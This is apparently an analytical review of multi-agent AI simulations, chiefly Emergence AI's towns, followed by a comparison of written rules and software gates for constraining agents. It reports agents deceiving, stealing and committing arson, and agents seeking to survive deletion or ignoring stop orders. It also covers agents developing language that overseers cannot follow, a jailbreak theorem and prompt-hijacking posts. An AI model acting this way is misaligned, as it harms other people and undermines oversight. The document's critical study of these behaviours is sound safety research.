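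The Claude world's total of 18 confirmed deceptions, the highest of any world, doesn't show that Claude was the most deceptive model. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flagged actions in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also lived much longer than the Grok agents. Per agent per day, the Claude world had 0.12 confirmed deceptions and the Grok world about 0.10. The classifier may have missed cases, especially in the Gemini world, because it received at most 300 characters of detail for each action and is related to the model in that world.

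The result is still a reason not to use crime as the only measure of safety. The paper lists deception among the prohibited acts when it describes the set-up, but the town's original constitution doesn't mention it. Elsewhere, the paper defines these "soft violations" as acts that break no explicit rule. The Claude agents may have obeyed the rules they could read and been less careful where there was no rule.

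When the team checked the records, it confirmed only 12 of the 28 actions that the classifier had flagged as deceptive in the mixed world, and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini world. Several of the false alarms were truthful accusations of theft or arson against another agent. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five worlds the team could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes.

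### Change over the 15 days

Akkil and colleagues say that the worlds differed visibly within the first week, so early monitoring might predict how a long run will end. Two of the worlds had died out by then, which makes their outcomes easy to predict. But a week of monitoring would have missed the flags in the Claude world, where the classifier flagged nothing on the first nine dates of the log. The first two flags came on the tenth date, and the total reached 29 by the seventeenth and last.

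If the six or so episodes had been equally likely on any day, the chance of all of them falling in the last eight days would be only about 1 per cent. That calculation treats the episodes as independent, and anyone who searches five worlds for patterns will find some by luck. Failed calls to the classifier also left up to 200 of the Claude agents' actions unchecked. Even so, this is the study's best evidence of drift, and the paper doesn't discuss it. An operator who had stopped the test after a week would have reported no crime or deception in the town.

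In the Gemini world, the classifier flagged 249 actions on the first seven dates and 514 on the last seven. Some of this increase may come from agents writing about old crimes, because the classifier counted an agent's note about a theft as another violation.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour reached a natural limit or that the agents developed some restraint, and it treats the curve's shape as important support for its claims about neighbours. A simpler explanation, from the company's account, is that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

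### Whether neighbours changed the agents

Emergence AI's most widely repeated claim is that a model's safety depends on the other agents around it. The company writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. The paper calls this "normative drift". In this report's terms, it would be a population effect, because the evidence compares behaviour in different worlds rather than at different times.

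The evidence consists of these rates:

| Model | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world | Agents in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.0% of actions | 0.04% | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |

Claude's increase comes from 3 violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed all three on day 10, after Flora, a Gemini agent, had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened Flora, listing what she had burned, and then stole from her twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations.

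Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed world. If the three acts count as one episode, and that episode was equally likely to happen at any of these actions, there was about a 69 per cent chance that it would fall in the mixed world. The comparison therefore can't establish that Kade's tendencies changed.

Kade's three acts on day 10 look like retaliation, which also doesn't fit the idea that a safe agent learns bad norms from its peers. An agent that had learned to steal would probably steal again, and from someone who had not provoked it. Kade targeted only Flora and committed no other violations in the whole run, so the acts weren't drift either. No one in the Claude world burned down Kade's home, so that world doesn't show how Kade would respond to arson.

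The fall in Grok's violations is harder to dismiss. The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok world's rate. The worlds lasted for different lengths of time, which could distort the comparison, but the classifier's daily totals allow a rough correction. Over the first four dates, it flagged 315 actions in the all-Grok world, or about 32 per agent, and 47 in the whole mixed world. Even if the three Grok agents had been responsible for all 47, they would have averaged about 16 each, half as many as in the all-Grok world.

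The roles may explain part of the difference. In the mixed world, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The intelligence specialist, whose role description includes "Take what you can", committed nine of the ten violations. Gemini ran Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose role calls for "physical confrontations", and Flora, the resource strategist, who may use her credits to "destabilize rivals". In the all-Grok world, Grok also ran Anchor and Flora, and both were in the fighting on the first evening.

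Akkil and colleagues reply that the violations depend on the model rather than the role. They note that Kade's violation rate was 3.6 per cent in the Grok world and 0.07 per cent in the mixed world, where Claude ran the character. But Kade's neighbours also differed between those worlds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the other agents. A better test would compare the same three Grok characters in both worlds, or rotate the models through the roles over several mixed runs.

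If Grok's fall comes from its neighbours, the agents need not have absorbed any norms. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back within a minute, and thefts and threats soon followed. If the victim doesn't hit back, the violence can end there. Agents that retaliate would commit fewer violations among peaceful neighbours and more among violent ones, which would explain both Grok's fall and Kade's outburst without any change in the agents themselves.

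The paper describes the norms inconsistently. It attributes Grok's restraint to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed world, but praises the Claude agents for continuing their research amid a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since two of the ten agents committed nearly all the violations.

Smaller experiments give better evidence that agents influence each other. In the naming-game study by Ashery and colleagues, groups of agents developed shared biases through interaction, and the result held for four different models. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, says in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, published by City St George's, that "Bias doesn't always come from within", and calls this a blind spot in safety work that looks at single models. However, agents give up nothing by agreeing on a name, so the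 study doesn't show whether a group could persuade its members to steal.

### How many crimes the mixed world had

The company reported 352 crimes in the mixed world, a figure that Huxiu and other outlets repeated, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper seems to count more kinds of act as crimes, so a difference in definitions would not explain its lower total. The 237 include Kade's threat, while the official definition of a crime covers only punches, thefts and arson.

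The classifier's total of 600 measures something different, because it includes failed attempts and agents' descriptions of crimes. The paper also gives the number of arsons by Flora as 28 in one place and 56 in another. Neither account explains these differences. Emergence says it has released the log of every tool call, so an outsider could resolve them by counting the calls.

Flora and Mira, two of the Gemini agents, committed most of the violations whichever total is correct. They committed 216 of the 237 in the lower total, or 91 per cent. If the true total is 352 and other agents committed all of the additional violations, the two would still have committed 61 per cent. The rates for each model are less certain, because those for the mixed world all use the lower total.

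Violation rates also varied widely around the Gemini average. Flora's was 7.8 per cent, Mira's was 3.1 and Anchor's was 0.6, although all three ran on the same model in the same town. Role, circumstances and chance must therefore affect the rate too.

### Mira's vote

The study's most famous story concerns Mira and Flora, who labelled each other romantic partners and went on an arson spree as their society fell apart, according to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal. In her diary, she described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

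The company's account doesn't specify which world this happened in, and all five worlds had a Mira and a Flora. SAN and Huxiu place it in the mixed world, and the survival figures support them. All ten agents in the Gemini world were alive at the end, so no one had voted Mira out in that world. Gemini ran the two characters in only one other world, the mixed one.

Verdict reports that Emergence called this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to terminate itself. The vote and its effect were real within the simulation. Mira's motive is much less certain, because a language model's diary entry is also writing in a familiar genre, like the farewell messages in TerraLingua. The town's constitution, which allows agents to "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves", may have made removal seem less final.

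Emergence also reports that Mira began treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether her public posts could influence them, and presents this as an awareness that nobody had explicitly programmed. Mira's role was behaviour analyst, with instructions to run social experiments, set up trust tests and "spread strategic information". Her methods therefore came from her prompt, though she extended them from agents to people.

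### Laws and research that the prompt suggested

Other achievements that seem spontaneous also have sources in the agents' instructions. On the first day in the Claude world, agents passed several laws, including a tax on inactivity that Flora had proposed. Her role description recommends taxes and says the economy should "punish inaction". The other Claude agents decided to pass the tax, but they didn't have to come up with the idea.

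In the mixed world, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls on day 12, with four predictions for others to check later. She cited earlier papers by agents, including one by Kade, and built a brick monument to residents who had died. Akkil and colleagues describe the two Claude agents' work as a self-organised research programme of a kind that short tests can't reveal. They are right about short tests, since an agent can't cite last week's paper in a one-hour test. But the agents were encouraged to do research, as the prompt calls science "the richest calling in Emergence World" and the constitution requires agents to back up claims with evidence that others can verify. The monument is more surprising, although preserving the town's history was part of Lovely's role.

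The platform itself could mislead the agents. The mixed world's residents proposed creating an agent called Lux, and the town hall's administrator, also a language model, which the company uses to manage proposals, marked the proposal as implemented. Survivors spent several days preparing, and Kade and Lovely published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. The paper presents this as a community trying to rebuild, but its audit also counts an agent's claim about Lux as verified misinformation. If that agent was relying on the administrator, it was wrong about Lux but not necessarily lying.

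### The second study

Emergence released the results of Emergence World 2 on 15 September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days while the researchers introduced disruptive events, such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, also mentions seven worlds and names seven model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The matching numbers suggest that each family had its own world. If so, the study had no mixed population and can't show whether Claude or Grok agents behave differently among agents from other families.

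It does offer a partial check on the first study. The Grok world again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This second early collapse strengthens the first study's result, at least for Grok in this kind of town. The other six worlds lasted more than two weeks, including one that ran on GPT-5.5. The GPT-5-mini agents in the first study had all died within a week, so a result for one version of a model may be weak evidence about another.

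The researchers tested how the agents responded to rumours by spreading a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. Barkley reports that agents who believed a shutdown was possible looked for ways to survive deletion. In another scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group. The second result is more useful for operators because it shows how a false claim can lead to a serious group decision even if no agent intends harm at the start.

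The survival efforts are harder to interpret. None of Szeider's agents, which had no assigned task, tried to keep running after its session ended. Residents of Emergence's first town, by contrast, had instructions to live and thrive and a warning in capitals that they would die without energy. Actualno reports that agents in the second study also had an overall goal for their lives. If the prompts were similar, agents that tried to avoid deletion may have been following instructions.

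According to Actualno, some agents kept pursuing an aim after receiving an order to stop, and some set themselves subgoals that nobody had given them. The agents may have defied the order or forgotten it. They made more than 850,000 calls to their models and used nearly 50 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At about 59,000 tokens per call, they were probably rereading long histories each time. An agent can overlook a single order among many notes about the original aim, much as Nachkov and colleagues' agent lost track of a request it hadn't stored. Researchers could test for forgetting by repeating the order in every prompt and checking whether the agents still ignored it.

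### A dialect that observers could not follow

The second study attracted most attention for how its agents talked. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, which draws on a Guardian report, says that the agents began inventing expressions within days and that people found their conversations harder to follow the longer the agents talked. One agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The researchers took this to mean that three independent reviewers had checked a paper and made it more accurate.

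The changes differed between models. Actualno reports that GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents became wordy and full of jargon. Antena 3's *„Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil*, a Romanian report that also draws on the Guardian, adds that Mistral agents used a phrase meaning "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder, told the Guardian that nobody had instructed the agents to invent a language and that they adopted one another's terms. If so, this is drift in the full sense, a lasting change over the run that the agents were not instructed to make.

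Some of the strangeness may have been there before the agents interacted. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions that are hard to process, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects. Emergence's examples contain the same features, such as papers that eat, ledgers that remember and a DeepSeek agent's phrase "a valve that can't be ghosted". Researchers could test how much the agents' interaction added by having the same models write alone about the same subjects for 16 days and measuring how well people understand the results.

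Nitta goes further. He told reporters there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than his team expected, but also said the team did not know why they communicated this way. In ČT24, two outside linguists offered more ordinary explanations. Tony Thorne of King's College London, who studies slang, compared the agents' language to *Finnegans Wake* and to professional jargon, which strengthens a group and can exclude outsiders. Niall Curry of the University of Birmingham suggested that agents might be saving effort and computing costs.

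Curry's explanation fits the GPT-5.5 agents but not the Gemini agents, whose messages grew longer. Thorne's fits both, since jargon can be brief or long-winded. Either explanation could hold without the agents intending to hide anything. Evidence of concealment would be stronger if agents wrote more obscurely when they thought people were reading, or used plain language for harmless matters and coded language for forbidden ones.

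The reports also disagree about which models were hardest to understand. Actualno says that Claude, GPT and Gemini communicated most opaquely and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral did so least. Emergence takes this as a sign that more advanced models behave less predictably. But Antena 3 lists DeepSeek's phrases among the most cryptic in the tests. Even if the reports agreed on the ranking, it would be weak support for Emergence's conclusion, because the seven models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides how advanced they are.

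Whatever the cause, people who can't follow an exchange between agents can't be sure what the agents have done, as Curry also points out. ČT24 notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July sometimes used ordinary English and sometimes strings of abbreviations that people could barely decipher. Operators who monitor agents by reading their messages may therefore lose the ability to do so during a long run, so they should also record what the agents do.

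### One run per world, and a company with something to sell

Emergence ran each version of the first study several times but published detailed figures for only one run of each. Akkil and colleagues say that the overall pattern was consistent across runs, although the numbers varied. That is reassuring, but a reader can't tell how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. A short table of survivors and crimes in every run would have been more informative than another indicator for the published runs.

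They also acknowledge that the models were cheaper versions and that the results should not be used as a ranking. Much of the coverage still ranked the models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported the study under a headline that called Claude "the safest". Each agent's prompt also named the model it ran on, so an agent might have acted to match its brand's reputation. Leaving out the name would remove this possibility without any drawback.

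The town makes crime easy and sometimes useful. Every agent needs influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to get it, while adding that violence is criminal. One theft can bring in ten credits, more than three times what an agent starts with. The arson tool's description tells an agent to use it only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which sounds like an instruction to play a role. Akkil and colleagues say the tools exist to create "genuine moral dilemmas". This is reasonable for comparing models, since all of them had the same tools and the Claude agents in their own world never used these three tools. But the total of 683 crimes doesn't indicate how often such agents would break rules in an office.

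Emergence AI's commercial interests also matter, because the company promotes its own skill in the kind of remedy its studies recommend. It says that no purely neural method can reliably keep agents within bounds, and concludes that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, in which a mathematical proof shows that software meets its specification. Its page of press clippings, *Emergence coverage*, lists 47 items about the first study and 42 about the second, along with an announcement from 6 October 2026 of record results in verified code generation and formal reasoning.

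The results could still be true, but neither study, as reported, compared a town with verified limits to one without them, so they can't show that the remedy works. The company's account of the first study says that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. A few paragraphs later, it states that the findings are not causal claims about the models, and this disclaimer describes the evidence more accurately.

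## Written rules and limits built into the world

The description of the arson tool in Emergence AI's first town called arson an extreme crime, but the software still set a building on fire whenever an agent standing near it asked. The company could have removed the arson tool or made it work only with the owner's consent. It left the tool in because it wanted to see what the agents would do. An operator who cares more about the buildings has four main ways to limit an agent that has no task:

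| Limit | What enforces it | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character or role description | The model's tendency to stay in character | A few sentences of text, and control over the details | The model interprets the character differently, or the character resists an instruction |
| Written rule | The model's tendency to follow instructions | Working out rules that fit the situation | The agent misreads, overlooks or disregards the rule |
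| Rule the agents vote on | The same tendency, unless software carries out the result | The agents' time, and the operator's control over the content | The agents pass vague rules that nobody enforces |
| Runtime gate | The environment's software | Programming and testing, and some useful actions that it blocks | Harm takes a route that the gate doesn't check, or the condition is wrong |

A runtime gate is a check in the environment's software that blocks an action unless stated conditions are met, whatever the agent intends. The other three work mainly through the text the model reads.

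### A character's "soul"

VEGA, a prototype for game characters that keep living in a world after the player leaves, relies on character descriptions. In Microsoft's *Vibe Gaming*, the player writes each character a "soul", free text about who the character is and how it might live. The soul influences what the character notices, which goals it pursues and how it treats others, but it "does not prescribe every action". Characters also accumulate memories and skills from experience. The demonstrations run in Luanti, an open-source game platform with worlds made of blocks. In one, an explorer called Nova discovers a threat and the player encourages her to retreat. Nova then scouts, Ares protects the group and Milo builds what they need to escape.

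A soul takes little effort to write and can guide a character through situations that nobody foresaw. But the player gives up some control, because a character can resist a request that conflicts with who it is. This probably makes for better stories, but a player who has written that Ares never abandons a friend may struggle to get him out of a burning house while a friend is still inside.

Microsoft reports no measurements, so we don't know how often characters act in keeping with their souls. Emergence AI's town gives some reason for doubt, since the same ten role descriptions produced no crimes when Claude ran the agents and 683 when Gemini did. A simple test for VEGA would be to run each soul several times and ask readers to match the unlabelled logs to the souls.

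### Written rules

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, kept the model fixed and changed only the rules. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gathered materials on a grid of 6 by 6 squares for two building projects. Every ten turns, the software removed the agent that had contributed least, which gave agents a reason to sabotage one another. The team scored each run as follows:

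S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is progress on the projects, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the frequency of aggressive acts. The software always removed four of the six agents, so the highest possible score was 0.6. Each set of rules, or constitution, had ten runs:

| Constitution | Example of a rule | Score | Productive actions | Aggressive actions | Social actions |
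|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Attack or steal from the other team | 0.000 | 37.5% | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | Never harm other agents | 0.249 | 24.8% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack only if survival demands it | 0.332 | 36.7% | 0.6% | 54.7% |
| Found by automated search | Deposit needed resources immediately | 0.556 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The automated search used a language model to rewrite constitutions over 30 rounds and kept the ones that scored well. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules work better than vague principles, because an agent told to be helpful has to work out what would help and often just sends a message.

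That is convincing for productivity, but the vague constitution did just as well on safety, since its agents committed no aggressive acts even though sabotage could have saved them. Relying on obedience is also risky, because the same model attacked and stole when the adversarial constitution instructed it to.

The comparison with Claude's constitution is less fair than it looks. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but the prompt in the appendix describes the game without mentioning the score. The search optimised that score directly, and two of the ten runs in its average come from the search itself.

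Written rules did much worse against a profit motive. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated two firms that sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. The firms could collude without communicating if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival. The team tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. When software monitored the market and could warn, fine or suspend a firm, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent.

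However, the enforcement condition added notices as well as penalties. Every round, firms received their current status and advice on how to restore it, whereas the written ban never changed. Testing notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from reminders. The software and the researchers also used the same public market results to detect collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered the penalties.

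The two experiments used different models, but the kind of rule may also matter. An attack is a single act that an agent can recognise before committing it, whereas dividing a market happens over many rounds, and no single choice of quantity clearly breaks the ban.

### Rules that agents vote on

Agents can also write the rules themselves. Project Sid's designers supplied the tax that its agents voted on, whereas *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) started some groups with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which became binding if a majority voted for them. Other groups had no constitution, or one found beforehand by an automated search. Each group had six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B and played one of three games, so these agents had goals too.

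The most informative of these was a public goods game. Each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. With m at 1.5, six players who contribute everything end the round with 15 tokens each, but a player who contributes nothing while the other five put in everything ends with 22.5. With m at 0.75, if all six contribute everything, each ends with 7.5, less than they started with.

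The search found its constitution with m at 1.5, and the researchers then imposed the same rules at lower values. The scores combine use of the pool, survival and free-riding within teams:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted on | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rule in the imposed constitution was still to contribute all 10 tokens, even when doing so made the whole group poorer. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier, m, and adapt. This is a good reason to let agents amend rules in a world that changes. However, the imposed rules' score hardly changed as m fell, so it is a poor measure of the wealth those rules destroyed. In a separate trading game, neither kind of constitution did better than having none.

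None of the 30 voting groups proposed that members should pay to punish one another, whereas the search found a rule that players should pay a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. Niranjani and colleagues stress the broader claim that no group proposed punishment, but one of their examples of a voted rule is a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. The 30 groups were also spread over three games, so only about ten played the public goods game. If each group had a one-in-ten chance of proposing a rule, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of ten groups proposed it.

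The researchers think that self-governing groups are reluctant to penalise their own members. A simpler explanation would be that enforcement is a burden on the enforcer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, points out that a rational agent may prefer to leave that burden to others.

It is also unclear whether punishment made the imposed rules succeed, because the same constitution ordered everyone to contribute. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Running the game again with the same constitution but no punishment rule would show whether punishment mattered.

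Agents without explicit goals can write many laws. The agents in Emergence AI's all-Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution. One of their first measures required public research claims to be testable, but residents still made false pleas for credits.

### Small failure rates over a long run

Descriptions and rules work only as long as the model complies, so a failure rate that looks negligible in a short test can matter a great deal in a world that never stops. If each action has a probability p of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in N actions is

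1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The two Claude agents in Emergence AI's mixed town broke the rules in about 0.04 per cent of their actions, which gives p = 0.0004. The last column of this table uses a lower rate of one failure in 8,168 actions:

| Actions | Chance of a violation, p = 0.0004 | Chance of a violation, p = 0.00012 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 70.6% |

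The two agents took 8,168 actions in about two weeks, so a pair like them would reach 10,000 in less than three weeks. To keep the chance of any violation below 1 per cent over that many actions, the chance of a violation on each action would have to be about one in a million.

The formula assumes that every action carries the same risk and that one violation does not affect the chance of another. The data behind p = 0.0004 do not fit this assumption, because all three violations were part of Kade's retaliation against the arsonist Flora. The last column therefore counts them as one failure. Even that rate comes from a single episode, so it is weak evidence about a town without arsonists, or one where every agent has a grievance. The table is better read as an illustration of how risk accumulates than as a forecast for Claude.

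### Whether training can guarantee compliance

Better training would lower p, but Akkil and colleagues argue that it can't provide a sufficient guarantee. They rely partly on a theorem that Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). It treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

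P is the model's probability distribution over text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. A score from −1 to 1 rates the behaviour in each sentence. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The model's parameters stay fixed.
- The average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable, so each new sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than β units of evidence that the text came from P₋.

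Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The length it needs, in sentences, is

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

In experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, the researchers estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5, the odds of the badly behaved part start at about 1 to 66 million. Each sentence in that part's style multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. After three sentences the odds are 1 to 20, and after four they are 7 to 1. So a few sentences can bring out a behaviour that is extremely rare in ordinary use.

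A second theorem covers models with a protective text at the start of the prompt, such as a written rule. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, an attacker can still succeed, but the length of the attacker's text must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the protective text. In a test on Llama 2, a standard protective text delayed the change by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also help it resist, so an attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

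The theorem proves only that a harmful prompt exists, not that an agent will come across one in an ordinary week. It would not apply if training had removed the behaviour completely, or if the badly behaved part of the model (P₋) began to behave well after certain prompts. It also covers only the next sentence, not a plan that an agent pursues for days. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used copies trained to misbehave instead. These copies did turn the original model's behaviour negative, which supports the mechanism but not every assumption.

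The theorem concerns chosen prompts, so Akkil and colleagues stretch it when they cite it as a reason to expect failures from drift or long-term pressure. It is more relevant when other agents can write text that an agent will read, as on Moltbook, where some posts contained commands meant to hijack the agents reading them. An operator of such a world can't treat good behaviour in tests as a guarantee, and experiments are still needed to find out how often the agents will fail.

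### How a gate works

A gate doesn't depend on the model's willingness to comply. Suppose an agent in Emergence AI's town wants to send a neighbour two credits:

1. The model produces a request that names the payment tool, the recipient and the amount.
2. The software checks the conditions against its own records. For a payment, it looks up whether the agent has enough credits. Other tools may require the agent to be in a particular place, to hold an invitation or to have another agent's consent.
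3. If the conditions hold, the software carries out the action and updates the world. If they don't, it refuses and nothing changes.
4. The agent receives the result and can try something else.

An agent without enough money cannot get past a correct gate by claiming to have it. For any action the gate covers, the probability p of breaking the rule is zero, however many times the agent tries.

The Gemini agents' crimes therefore resulted from the platform's design as well as the model. The platform could already check for consent, but for punches and thefts it checked only that the agents were close together. If it had required the owner's consent before anyone took credits, no agent could have stolen any. Omitting that check suits an experiment, but would be hard to defend in a system that handles real money.

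Gates also create problems for the agents. Residents can recharge only at home, so one that runs low across town can't recharge there, even if it has enough credits.

### What gates miss

Agents can do many kinds of harm using only actions that there is good reason to allow. The false pleas for credits in the Claude town, for example, were ordinary messages. In the mixed town, Genome tried to send a credit when its balance was too low. The software blocked the payment, but it did not stop Genome from announcing two seconds later that it had sent the credit.

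Blocking all speech about money would also silence agents that really needed help. Displaying the sender's true balance beside any request for credits might work better. The prompt already listed a rough credit bracket for each resident, so neighbours could partly check such requests, but an exact figure would be harder to overlook. Even then, the software could not verify a promise about next week or a claim about someone's motives.

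A gate enforces the condition its designers wrote, even if it is mistaken. The town's constitution requires votes from 70 per cent of all agents to pass a proposal, but elsewhere Akkil and colleagues describe a vote among the eligible agents present at the town hall. If four of the ten residents attend and three vote in favour, the proposal fails under the constitution but passes if only those present are counted. The difference could decide whether a resident is permanently removed, since agents can vote on that too.

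Some gates also contain a language model. One model in the town decides whether a blog post is good enough to raise its author's influence. Another has to approve the code before an agent's new tool becomes available to everyone. The software enforces these decisions strictly, but they can be wrong at some rate p, so the compounding problem returns. The town hall's administrator has the same weakness, as its mistake about Lux showed.

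Akkil and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards: a well-trained model, gates on its actions, oversight of the agent population and outside monitoring. This is sensible, provided that the layers don't share a weakness. For example, if an AI code reviewer is built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may miss the same mistake.

### Memory, maps and conversations

Operators also influence agents through features of the world that look neutral, such as memory length. In TerraLingua, populations whose agents could see their last 20 steps lasted less than half as long as the standard populations. A longer memory can also crowd out the operator's instructions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), each of 50 agents has a fixed character description and a memory it writes itself. As the memory grows, the description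 can become a smaller part of what the model reads.

Map size affects how much agents need one another. Kumar and colleagues found that agents sent almost no messages under the best constitution, but those agents could see a block of 3 by 3 squares, a quarter of the whole map. On a grid of 50 by 50, like TerraLingua's, the same view would cover less than half of 1 per cent, and a message about distant food could be far more useful. Talking also used up a turn in their game. Niranjani and colleagues allowed a message and a physical action in the same turn, and imposed rules still scored higher than voted ones on the grid, 0.458 to 0.319. Saving turns therefore can't be the only reason such rules work. Neither team varied the size of the map.

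Who can talk to whom matters because agents respond to local majorities. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its stance only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so at around 40 to 50 per cent. Both models are now old, but the difference shows that the same network may not suit every model.

Suppose 10 agents in a population of 50 hold a false belief. An agent that doesn't hold it and hears from everyone meets about 20 per cent disagreement, too little to move either model. If it hears from only five others, chosen at random, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least two of them hold the belief. Two out of five is enough to reach GPT-4o-mini's lower threshold. Small circles can slow the spread of a false belief between groups, but they also make it more likely that a few agents will adopt it.

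An operator could test different networks using a method from *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. At scheduled points, the software copies each agent, including its memory, and questions the copy outside the world. The original never sees the questions, so they can't change what it believes or says next.

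## Scarcity, payment and penalties

Operators can decide what agents need by choosing what is scarce, what earns income and what costs something. If recharging costs three credits and the library pays two for an essay, some agents will probably start writing essays without being assigned any.

### How an energy bill becomes an aim

Suppose a designer gives an agent one point for every poem, and it can write one poem per step. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the world removes any agent that reaches zero. The agent has ten units left, and a charger five steps away would bring it up to 100. If it stays put, it writes ten poems before it disappears. If it walks to the charger first, it can write 100 afterwards. An agent trained to maximise its points will therefore learn to recharge, although the designer rewarded only poems. Most other rewards would have the same effect, because a removed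 agent can't collect them.

The evolved foragers on the simulated beach didn't need to make this calculation, because those that failed to eat left no descendants. Whether a language model that doesn't learn during a run tries to pay its bill depends on the habits it already has.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested this with eight models and a prompt that described the world but set no goal. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still used one unit per step. Each agent could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

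The researchers also told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison in every trial.

The study concludes that pre-training gives all these models survival-oriented habits, but the results don't fully support this. The need for energy seems to create a survival aim in only some models. The wording of the prompt may matter too, since GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when the prompt described the world as a game. Judging by the percentages, there were probably six trials per condition, so attacks would have fallen from five to one. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

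Charging agents for a resource also creates demand for the currency they pay with. In Emergence AI's town, Akkil and colleagues made agents buy energy with credits, so an agent trying to survive had a reason to earn, beg for or steal credits.

### The largest catch a lake can sustain

Agents that meet their needs from a shared supply can end up in a social dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied such dilemmas in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim.

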